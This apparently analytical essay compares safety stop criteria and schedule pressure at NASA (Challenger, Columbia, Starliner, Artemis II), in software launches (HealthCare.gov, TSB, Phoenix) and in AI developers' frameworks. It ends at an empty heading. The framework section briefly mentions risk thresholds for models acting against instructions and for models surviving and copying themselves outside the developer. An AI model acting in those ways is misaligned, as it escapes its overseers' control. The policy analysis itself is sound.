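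Lund later said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Under this reversed burden of proof, his lack of data counted against him.

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. But all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be below 0.5%. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident. The comparison needed no new tests and would have taken a few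 minutes.

Mulloy also objected to the timing. NASA had no launch commit criterion for joint temperature, and he said Thiokol was proposing to write one "on the eve of launch". He added that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or later the next day. By arguing about a new rule, Mulloy made caution look like a delay of months, when this one launch might have needed a delay of only hours.

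The launch director and the officials at Levels I and II heard nothing about the dispute.

### Schedule pressure or a drifting standard

The Rogers Commission described NASA as straining to keep to its schedule. The agency planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already stretched its staff and spare parts. It held Challenger's final readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's recovered boosters also had damaged seals. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". It found no sign of pressure from outside NASA, and everyone who took part in the decision denied under oath that there had been any.

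The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that the drive for 24 flights had created pressure, but it blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. In its view, the joint had stopped working as designed once gas got past the protective putty, and NASA and Thiokol neglected that failure in March 1984 when they accepted what its report calls an "allowable degree of erosion".

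The effect of a launch date is clearest in a plan NASA never carried out, to launch two planetary probes from the shuttle in May 1986 using Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile fuel. If NASA missed May and early June, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. By January it had granted several safety waivers, with others pending, and had decided not to give these two Centaurs the safety improvements planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, when the May date no longer applied, it allotted more than $75 million to operational and safety improvements for the same two Centaurs.

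In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Challenger's managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. In her account, the amount of damage that counted as acceptable grew a little with each flight, a process she named the normalisation of deviance, mentioned earlier. After each successful flight, engineers compared the next, slightly larger deviation with the last one they had accepted, not with the original design. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) also presents her idea of "structural secrecy", in which information fails to reach the people who need it because of an organisation's layers, even though no one means to hide it.

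Good evidence supports her reading. According to an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, NASA's own investigators found that the readiness review had followed established procedures but failed to deal with critical problems in the boosters. Hardy said he would accept a no from Thiokol, which suggests he was not determined to launch. NASA had also called off a launch earlier the same day because of crosswinds. The Commission described something close to drift when it found that managers had accepted a growing risk because they "got away with it last time".

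But people followed the rules only up to a point. Mulloy's launch constraint should have been reported to Level II, and Thiokol's managers knew that their engineers objected. Vaughan's account also leaves open why NASA kept flying while it studied the seals instead of grounding the shuttle. The obvious reason is the flight schedule. Schedule pressure probably had most of its effect in the two years before the teleconference, by making each small relaxation of the standard attractive. By the night of the teleconference, the standard had been relaxed so far that people could defeat its purpose without feeling that they were breaking a rule.

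### Columbia and the date for the space station

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up during re-entry with seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced "intense schedule pressure" to an "artificial requirement" to deliver a section of the International Space Station, called Node 2, by a certain date.

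That date was 19 February 2004. The station was badly over budget, and NASA had to show that it could keep to a schedule or risk being left with a much smaller station than it wanted. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch. According to the board, they dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the inquiry, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while workers lower down all reported a lot of it. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes him calling this "a complete miscommunication". If the inquiry had interviewed only the decision makers, it would have concluded that the date had no effect.

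The shuttle's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam. It shed some on most flights, and over two decades NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job. In October 2002 a large piece came off near the front of the tank and dented part of a booster. NASA had classified earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, which it had to resolve or explain before the next launch. This time managers instead assigned an "action" to study the cause, and later moved its due date until after Columbia's planned return. The next shuttle flew in November, on the rationale that the tank was safe and presented no new concerns, and Columbia followed in January.

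No one had to waive a stop criterion for these flights, because none applied under the new label. This is harder to detect than Mulloy's waivers, because a reader of the records would find an open action with a due date, and the problem would seem to be getting proper attention.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and didn't get them. Like Thiokol's engineers, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Managers were also thinking about the next flight, because a finding that foam was dangerous would have delayed that flight and, in turn, Node 2.

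The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational system had failed in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that compares the two, so this conclusion doesn't independently support her account. The sequence of events supports it more firmly, because NASA repeated the pattern with a different part even though it knew about Challenger and had the Commission's report.

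The Rogers Commission wrote of "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often and recommended a flight rate that matched the agency's resources, as NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board had to make much the same recommendation.

### A separate technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) wanted to stop the people responsible for the schedule from granting waivers. It recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for costs or dates. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have lifted his own constraint, and the shuttle's managers could not have relabelled the foam.

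NASA set up an authority under its chief engineer in 2005, then reorganised it the following year and spread the role among engineers at its field centres. Members of the group that had assessed NASA's preparations to fly again were sceptical about the wider reform. In observations published by SpaceRef, they thought that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to satisfy before the next launch and had missed chances to fix the organisational failings behind both accidents. They wrote before the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, so they could not judge the new authority by its decisions. On that flight the tank lost another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped launching for almost a year.

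The authority was first seriously tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men accepted his decision because a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station, and Discovery flew safely in July. One of Griffin's reasons was the schedule, since waiting would have left less time for later flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010.

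The criterion didn't hold in that case, but the process was much better than in 1986. The objections reached the top of NASA, Griffin overruled them openly, and the objectors recorded their position. This resembles the escape clause described earlier, except that Griffin faced no fixed penalty for using it. The safe landing doesn't settle whether he was right, for the reasons given in the section on near misses.

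### Starliner

In 2024 NASA had to decide whether Boeing's Starliner capsule was safe enough to bring its crew home. The capsule had launched on 5 June with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a test flight of eight to 14 days. On the way to the space station, several thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA spent the summer studying flight data and testing thrusters on the ground. Boeing argued that Starliner was safe enough to carry the crew, but in August NASA decided to bring it back empty. It landed in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

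NASA overruled Boeing, which was confident in Starliner, whereas in 1986 it had pressed a cautious contractor to agree to a launch. Unlike Challenger's managers, NASA could also leave the astronauts on the station to wait for another ride, which reduces the loss from delay in the cutoff model. Boeing and NASA still had a good deal to lose, because returning the spacecraft empty would publicly show doubts about its safety.

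A report that NASA released on 19 February 2026 makes the decision look less reassuring. Independent investigators had found hardware failures, gaps in the capsule's qualification, leadership mistakes and a breakdown of culture. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". NASA only then declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it had also used for Challenger and Columbia, as Bloomberg's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes. Nobody was hurt on Starliner, and NASA based the classification on the loss of control and the financial damage.

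So the return decision held only in part. NASA kept the crew out of a spacecraft it didn't trust, but it had accepted that spacecraft for launch, and it took 20 months to classify the flight properly. The findings also count against the reforms after Columbia, because the agency's wider goals could still influence engineering decisions after technical authority had existed for almost two decades. But the investigation covers a single mission, so it can't show how many other decisions the authority improved.

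### Artemis II

The launch window for NASA's first attempt to send astronauts around the Moon in more than 50 years opened on 6 February 2026. In a fuelling rehearsal on 2 and 3 February, liquid hydrogen leaked where the supply line meets the rocket. Engineers filled the tanks but ended the rehearsal when the leak grew again with only minutes left in the countdown, according to Discover Magazine's *NASA’s Artemis II Mission Now Targeting March 2026 Launch*. NASA gave up the February dates the same day. After a helium problem, it took the rocket off the pad and moved the launch to April at the earliest (DW, 2026).

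Missing one Artemis 2 launch window meant waiting about four weeks for the next. Astronomy's *Why NASA’s Artemis 2 Moon shot will slip to March* lists five possible launch days between 6 and 11 March and five more between 1 and 6 April. The crew also had to leave quarantine, which they had entered on 21 January.

NASA had made the delay easier to accept by calling March the "earliest possible launch opportunity", a forecast it could revise without breaking a promise. Isaacman said that the agency had "fully anticipated encountering challenges" and that rehearsals exist to find them. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NASA's long-awaited moonshot with astronauts is off until at least March* (2026) reports that hydrogen leaks had also delayed the rocket's first flight three years earlier, so the rehearsal caught a fault that NASA already knew about and had not managed to fix.

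### Whether measured limits hold better

These missions suggest that a criterion holds better when staff can read it from an instrument during a countdown than when managers have to judge it weeks ahead. Two more examples come from Starliner. In May 2024 engineers found a small helium leak in the capsule, and after weeks of review NASA and Boeing decided to fly without repairing it. On 1 June a fault in a ground computer stopped the countdown automatically with less than four minutes to go, and nobody launched until the 5th. (More helium leaks appeared in flight, but the thruster failures were a separate problem.)

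| Criterion or problem | How NASA assessed it | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswinds, Challenger | Measured on the day | One day | Held |
| Weather where ships recover the boosters, Challenger | Measured the night before, advisory only | Probably a day or more | Launched anyway |
| Booster seals, 1985–86 | Judged at each review | Possibly months | Waived repeatedly |
| Foam loss, 2002 | Judged weeks before | Possible delay to Node 2 | Relabelled, flights continued |
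| Helium leak, Starliner | Judged over several weeks | Removing and repairing the capsule | Launched anyway |
| Ground computer, Starliner | Automatic, minutes before | Four days | Held |
| Hydrogen leak, Artemis II | Measured in rehearsal | About a month | Held |

NASA stopped in three of the four cases where the criterion was a measurement and in none of the three that needed judgement. But seven famous cases are not a fair sample, and they differ in the delay a stop would cause as much as in the method of deciding. A countdown stop usually delays a launch by a day or two, while a design fault can ground a fleet. Artemis II is the most useful case because NASA acted on a measurement even though doing so delayed the launch by a month.

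The only measured limit that did not hold was advisory. On the eve of Challenger's launch, the weather at sea was outside the limits for the booster recovery ships. Mulloy reported this to the programme manager, who went ahead. That may have been sensible, since the likely loss was some parachutes and other equipment. But it suggests that an instrument reading does little to stop a launch unless a rule requires stopping.

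Challenger also offers something closer to a controlled comparison. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F and were overruled, but the same limit would have stopped the launch if it had been a formal rule. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that if 53°F had been in the launch commit criteria, "we wouldn't have launched". He said this after the accident, when it was easy to say, but it fits the way he and his colleagues had treated the crosswinds the day before the launch. To launch below a formal limit, an official in his position would also have needed a waiver from people who had not heard about the problem.

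A measured limit can protect only against a danger that someone has thought to measure. On the morning of the Challenger launch, a NASA team checking the pad for ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters. It read about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one, which later failed. The team did not report the readings because no criterion covered the boosters' surface temperature. Charles Stevenson, who led the team, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the boosters had no such limits.

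A launch limit based on the wrong measurement can be worse than no limit, because it can be used to argue for launching. NASA had a 40°F minimum for the average temperature of the boosters' propellant, and Mulloy relied on it during the argument that night, since the propellant was at 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, replied that so much propellant would barely cool even after several hours at 100 degrees below zero. The boosters therefore met the limit, but the reading gave almost no information about the seals.

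Someone therefore has to decide, well before any countdown, what to measure and where to set the limit. That decision needs the same judgement that failed over the seals and the foam, and it is also open to schedule pressure. Mulloy resisted a 53°F limit because it would have stopped flights until spring. Deciding early lets engineers argue about a general rule before a particular launch depends on it. NASA had a year to do this after the cold flight of January 1985, but Thiokol's engineers first proposed the limit less than a day before Challenger's launch.

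## Official reviews of software launched on a fixed date

NASA's launch teams had written limits that could stop a countdown. Governments and banks also launch large computer systems on fixed dates, usually with vaguer rules about when to stop. When such launches fail badly, auditors, regulators or lawyers sometimes use emails and test reports to reconstruct the decision to launch, as they did for the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov, the British bank TSB's move to a new computer system, and the Canadian government's payroll system, Phoenix.

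### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US government to run an insurance marketplace for states that didn't build their own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), planned to open the marketplace's website on 1 October 2013. The law required only that coverage begin by 1 January 2014. But some staff and contractors thought the October date was a legal deadline, according to a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017).

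The Inspector General's team interviewed 86 people and found no sign that CMS had seriously discussed a delay. Because the White House had publicly committed to the date, the main contractor, CGI Federal, didn't ask for more time. Some officials feared that missing the date would help members of Congress who wanted to repeal the law. Yet CMS had postponed a launch before, when its website for Medicare's drug benefit missed three promised dates and opened three weeks late.

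Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about HealthCare.gov. The consultancy TurningPoint wrote 11 highly critical technical reports, which went only to technical staff, while a review by McKinsey went only to senior officials. In July 2013 CGI Federal was late with a fairly simple tool for creating accounts, and CMS found 105 defects in it. The agency responded by postponing features, including the Spanish-language site, but kept the launch date.

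CMS had rules that should have stopped the launch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared those rules with what CMS did. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) covers contracts and approvals, and a 2015 GAO report covers testing.

| CMS's rule or plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hold the final readiness review at least six months before launch | CMS moved it to September 2013 and held only part of it |
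| Get a governance board's approval before each new phase | GAO found no evidence of any approval |
| Test the whole system from end to end | CMS didn't do this before launch |
| Fix or mitigate critical defects before launch | Reviewers found 45 critical code errors in September, and many defective components went live |

CMS wrote the stop criterion for critical defects before it had the results. The launch went ahead even though the results met that criterion. Other rules were too vague to stop anything. GAO found that all 14 test plans for the main system lacked detailed criteria for deciding whether a test had passed.

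CMS handled security risks more formally. Federal guidelines require a senior official to accept a system's security risks in writing. On 24 September the agency's chief information security officer warned that the main system hadn't had enough security testing. Officials decided that someone more senior than usual should sign the authorisation, and the head of CMS did so three days later. The authorisation lasted only six months and required further tests, which CMS carried out in December. This was a fairly good waiver because it had a named signatory, conditions and an expiry date. But its conditions dealt with security, and the site failed for other reasons.

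On 26 September CMS found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. It asked the hosting company to double capacity within 72 hours, and the company did. On 1 October about 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and outages began within two hours. Only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. The added capacity couldn't make up for faults in the software, which sometimes sent more than 100 database requests for an operation that needed one or two.

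CMS and a team of outside engineers had the site working for most users by 1 December, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. So a launch two months later might still have met the law's actual deadline. But a quiet delay might not have led to the same repairs, because the government recruited those engineers only after the site had failed publicly.

### TSB

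TSB ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and had the right to use them until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own system. TSB expected the move to save £160 million a year, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

When Sabadell made its bid, it set a target of the end of 2017. TSB planned backwards from that date, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) criticises as "right-to-left" planning. In September 2017, with the work well behind, TSB decided it needed a new plan. It acknowledged that the original date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly. Nine days later it again chose the date first, publicly announcing a move in the first quarter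 of 2018, almost a month before the board approved the new plan.

The new plan also fell behind. TSB had intended to run most of its tests one after another, but it ran some in parallel and reduced the scope of others, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers. The most damaging cut was to the testing of the system's two data centres, which were meant to run together so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together under heavy use, but a few weeks before the move, its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the system, to test only one. The department saw this as a purely technical matter, so it didn't record the decision or refer it to more senior managers.

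On 18 April 2018, the day after testing ended, the board considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. It included senior managers' statements that their departments were ready. The regulators found that the board didn't appear to have sufficiently discussed the ambitious timetable, the departures from the testing plan or the limits of the audits behind the assurances. SABIS had written on 5 April that it was confident, although some tests were unfinished, and TSB never asked for an updated letter.

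TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts online or through the app, according to Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018). The phone lines and branches couldn't cope with the customers who turned to them instead. TSB received 225,492 complaints over the following year, paid £32.7 million in redress and didn't return to normal until December. In 2022 it was fined £29.75 million by the FCA and £18.9 million by the Prudential Regulation Authority. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620.

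TSB had commissioned its own inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May, which concluded in 2019 that neither the system nor SABIS had been ready. The firm also criticised TSB for moving nearly all its customers at once without giving the board a full set of alternatives.

The board disputed parts of the report. TSB (2019) replied that SABIS was supposed to build the two data centres identically but had set up parts of them differently, and that this was a key cause of the disruption. It said the evidence before the board had "signalled readiness", citing nine successful rehearsals and earlier transition events, and a pilot with more than 1,600 staff. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, said the decision to test one data centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). He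 also complained of the report's "scattergun approach" in City AM's *TSB IT meltdown*.

These objections are partly right. A board can't question a decision it doesn't know about, and the FCA thinks the missing test would probably have found the fault. But the test was in TSB's own plan, so a one-page list of the planned tests and their results would have revealed the gap far better than 972 pages of assurances. The pilot also had only about one participant for every 3,000 customers, so it couldn't show how the system would behave under full load.

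A week after the failure, IBM (2018) told TSB's board it had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria", though it had been working with TSB for only three days and called its conclusions early hypotheses. The regulators later reported that TSB did require satisfactory testing before launch, but that its IT department could change what counted as the test. The results therefore never met a criterion for stopping the launch. NASA's managers similarly avoided such a criterion by relabelling the loss of foam.

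### Phoenix

The Canadian government wanted Phoenix to replace a 40-year-old payroll system and save about C$70 million a year. In *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the Auditor General of Canada traced many of Phoenix's faults to a 2012 decision to keep to the approved budget of C$155 million, although IBM, the contractor, had estimated that the system would cost C$274 million. To stay within the budget, the officials in charge removed or postponed functions and shortened the work. They removed a function for retroactive pay, which the government owes whenever it agrees a pay rise late.

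They also cancelled a pilot with one department that would have shown whether Phoenix could pay people correctly. The Auditor General found that they hadn't fully tested the system before launch and hadn't told the head of their department about serious problems they knew of. They launched Phoenix in February 2016, a decision the Auditor General judged unreasonable given the information available at the time.

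The first stage of the launch, on 24 February, covered about 120,000 employees, and the second, on 21 April, added about 170,000 more. Pay problems appeared after the first stage, but the government kept to the date of the second. By mid-2017, outstanding underpayments and overpayments totalled more than C$520 million. Returning to the old arrangements would have been difficult because the government had already cut the jobs of many of the pay advisers who ran them.

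### Hindsight

Governments and companies commission these reviews after failures, so the reviewers see warnings that came true. How much 18 warnings should have worried CMS depends partly on how many a successful project receives. One CMS official remembered thinking that "it is always like this on major projects". Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of large projects fail, and that managers receive serious warnings about 90% of the failures and 50% of the successes. A project with serious warnings would then have a 31% chance of failing. That risk justifies a closer look, but carrying on wouldn't necessarily be reckless.

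Knowing the cause also makes one omission stand out, but before TSB's launch the data-centre test was one of many things managers could worry about. Even *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), which draws lessons from the fines, acknowledges the role of hindsight. Because TSB settled, it never contested the regulators' findings at a tribunal.

Documents from before a launch are better evidence than later interviews because they were written when nobody knew how the launch would go. GAO's count of 45 critical errors comes from an assessment in September 2013. GAO also found, in contract documents, a CMS estimate from March that only 65% of the main system would be ready by September. The reviews are therefore fairly reliable on which rules the organisations broke, but less reliable on whether following them would have prevented the failure.

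### Google's error budget

Some software companies use a stop criterion that leaves much less to be decided in a meeting before launch. Google's engineers set a reliability target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is the service's error budget, so a service that receives one million requests in that time can fail 1,000 of them. Under the example policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that exceeds its budget must stop releasing new features until the service is back within its target.

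Suppose a faulty release causes 600 failures and an unrelated outage a week later causes 500. The total is 1,100, so the team freezes its releases. The count covers only the most recent four weeks, so the freeze ends once enough old failures have dropped out, provided that few new ones replace them. The rule therefore has a measurement, a threshold and a condition for resuming releases. CMS's test plans and TSB's assurances mostly lacked these. The rule also gives developers a reason to be careful, since a bad release can block their next one.

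The policy permits fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults during a freeze. If the team's own bug or mistake used up the budget, its engineers must work on reliability. They may keep developing features, but not release them, if the cause was a company-wide network failure or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. The same applies if the failures came from artificial test traffic or didn't affect users. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or the response.

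These exceptions leave room for argument about what counts as a failure and who caused it. The calculation can be automatic, but people still have to impose the freeze unless engineers build it into the release software. There is little evidence on how often teams obey. Google has published the policy and accounts by companies that adopted similar targets, but apparently not how many services exceeded their error budgets or how many of those then froze releases. The practice is also easier to follow than most safety rules, because a freeze typically delays some features by a few weeks rather than cancelling a product.

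An error budget can't stop a first launch, since a new service has no record of failures. It also gives every failed request the same weight. After TSB's move, some customers could see other people's accounts, and a monitoring system might count such a page as a success because it loaded without an error.

### Launches that can be undone

Software companies can often release a new version to a small share of users, watch for faults and restore the old version if they find any. If the service above receives its million requests evenly over four weeks, a release that breaks every request will use up the error budget in about 40 minutes. If only 1% of users get the new version, the same fault will take nearly three days to use it up. If engineers roll back after an hour, about 15 requests will have failed, compared with about 1,500 in a full release.

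In the cutoff model, gradual rollout reduces H, the harm from a bad launch. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would do 1,000 units of harm if everyone used it. Launching to everyone at once has an expected harm of 100 units. Launching first to 1% of users, with a 90% chance of catching the fault then, reduces the expected harm to about 11. Most of what remains comes from faults that the first stage misses, so halving the size of that stage would reduce the expected harm very little, but raising the chance of detection to 95% would reduce it to about 6.

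Some faults appear only when all customers are using a system, so a small first stage won't reveal them. At TSB, the services already running on the new system were simpler than those that followed, and their success gave the bank false confidence. IBM described a sounder approach from an earlier bank project. In that project, the bank ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what went wrong. It then opened the system to the project team, other staff, selected customers and new customers in turn, before moving everyone else.

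Gradual rollout can also weaken schedule pressure. A company that opens its product to 1% of users on the announced date has kept part of its promise, and pausing there is less embarrassing than cancelling. But a pause helps only if managers are willing to order one, and Phoenix's managers kept to their second date despite the problems with the first stage. Knowing that faults can be fixed later can also make people careless before launch. One CMS official described the launch of HealthCare.gov as a test of the system. A health department official later said that "launching to 300 million Americans on day one was a crazy idea".

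TSB could not return to the Lloyds system once it had moved its customers, just as an AI developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. A launch that can't be reversed needs stronger evidence beforehand, and waiting for that evidence can cost less than a failure. *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) put the cost of TSB's failure at £370 million. With expected savings of £160 million a year, a three-month delay would have cost TSB about £40 million. Leaving out the cost of keeping the project team together, the delay would have been worthwhile if it had lowered the chance of such a failure by at least 11 percentage points.

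## AI developers' written release rules and how they changed

TSB's IT department could redefine the test that the new banking system had to pass. An AI developer has even more control, because it writes, interprets and amends its own safety framework. Successive versions of a framework are useful evidence because they are dated and anyone can compare the wording before and after a model came close to a threshold.

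### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

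The promise is worded as "will not" rather than "may", and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise one and still keep the promise. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI (2025) cited the Preparedness Framework it had published in December 2023, which it called "a living document". OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation now draws on and refers to these frameworks, so a company that loosens its own rules may also affect what the law expects of others.

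### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored each model before and after safeguards. Only a model that scored Medium or lower with safeguards "can be deployed", and only one that scored High or lower "can be developed further".

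The limits were clear, but OpenAI planned to measure the second score, for the model with safeguards, by rerunning the same tests. A model that refuses to write attack code will do badly on a test of writing attack code, even if an attacker could quickly get around the refusals. OpenAI called this method "flawed" in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now lists the ways a severe harm could happen, chooses safeguards against each one and tests how well they work. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

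OpenAI's updated framework is a better way to study safeguards, but it replaced a score with a judgement. A model rated High can be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets the passing standard for each launch. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the text "isn't much of a commitment".

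Other changes went in both directions:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical ability to attack software | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Models acting against instructions inside OpenAI | One condition, for Critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, for models rated High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
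| Helping anyone at all make a known biological weapon | Critical | High | Looser |
| Surviving and copying itself outside OpenAI | Critical | A research topic with no limits attached | Looser |
| Persuasion | Limits on release and development | Moved out of the framework | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent experts "will" audit the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "when available and feasible" | Looser |
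| Tests during training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At a chosen checkpoint, if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk | Looser |

OpenAI also changed when it would rate a model Critical for automating AI research. In 2023, a model could qualify by finding and confirming, on its own, a way to double the efficiency of computing. In 2025, it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI can confirm the second criterion only after several months of faster progress, so a halt that depended on it would start too late. A timely halt therefore depends on OpenAI recognising that a model is a superhuman researcher.

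In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only named and measurable dangers. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it finds the danger plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to repair. The team that checked Challenger's launch pad for ice similarly took a reading that mattered but had no criterion to compare it with.

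### What a Critical cybersecurity rating required

A zero-day is a flaw that the makers of a piece of software don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. Under the 2025 definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can do either of two things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help;
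- devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry out the whole attack, given only a general goal.

The second condition is the same as in 2023. The first used to require exploits in all software projects, which no evaluator could ever demonstrate, so a company could always have avoided the rating by pointing to a program the model hadn't broken. OpenAI dropped that requirement 16 months before it had a model that might qualify for the rating.

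The two versions set different requirements for a Critical model. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could keep making it more capable only if safeguards brought its score down to High. To release it, OpenAI had to bring the score down to Medium, which covers a model that speeds up skilled attackers but can't break into well-defended targets on its own. Limiting access to trusted users could count towards the lower score. OpenAI also needed reliable evidence that the model would not start such attacks unless someone explicitly told it to.

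Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It must also have sufficient safeguards in place during development. The restart condition is weak, even though the halt sounds tougher than the 2023 rule. OpenAI decides what the Critical standard contains, and its appendix gives example safeguards only for High. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "further development" means work on one model or on all of them, or whether safety work may continue, which the 2023 version expressly allowed.

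OpenAI seems to have known that this part was unfinished. It wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical, but it did not promise to do so, and the forecast was wrong. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the 2025 text.

The rules are also vague about a model that might be Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused some internal work on the model as a result. This puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe, unlike the discussion the night before Challenger's launch. But the 2025 framework doesn't require OpenAI to treat every doubtful case this way.

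### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2023 rules had no exception for competition, but the company added one in 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust" its own requirements. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

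Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 50. The clause would let OpenAI lower its requirement to 51. OpenAI couldn't go lower unless another developer did, so the clause doesn't allow a race to zero, but the least careful developer determines how low OpenAI can go.

Much then depends on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. If the rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 0.5% chance, the combined risk is about 5.5%. If weaker safeguards raised the risk from OpenAI's model to 2%, the combined risk would be 6.9%, an increase of about a quarter. OpenAI gives no figure for deciding whether this is allowed.

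OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions. When its internal advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". The conditions in the rivals clause don't apply here, so a competitor's careless launch could make the same safeguards look adequate without any public announcement. This waiver is harder to spot than the rivals clause because it is part of the definition of "sufficient" and has no heading of its own.

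### The rewrite announced in August 2026

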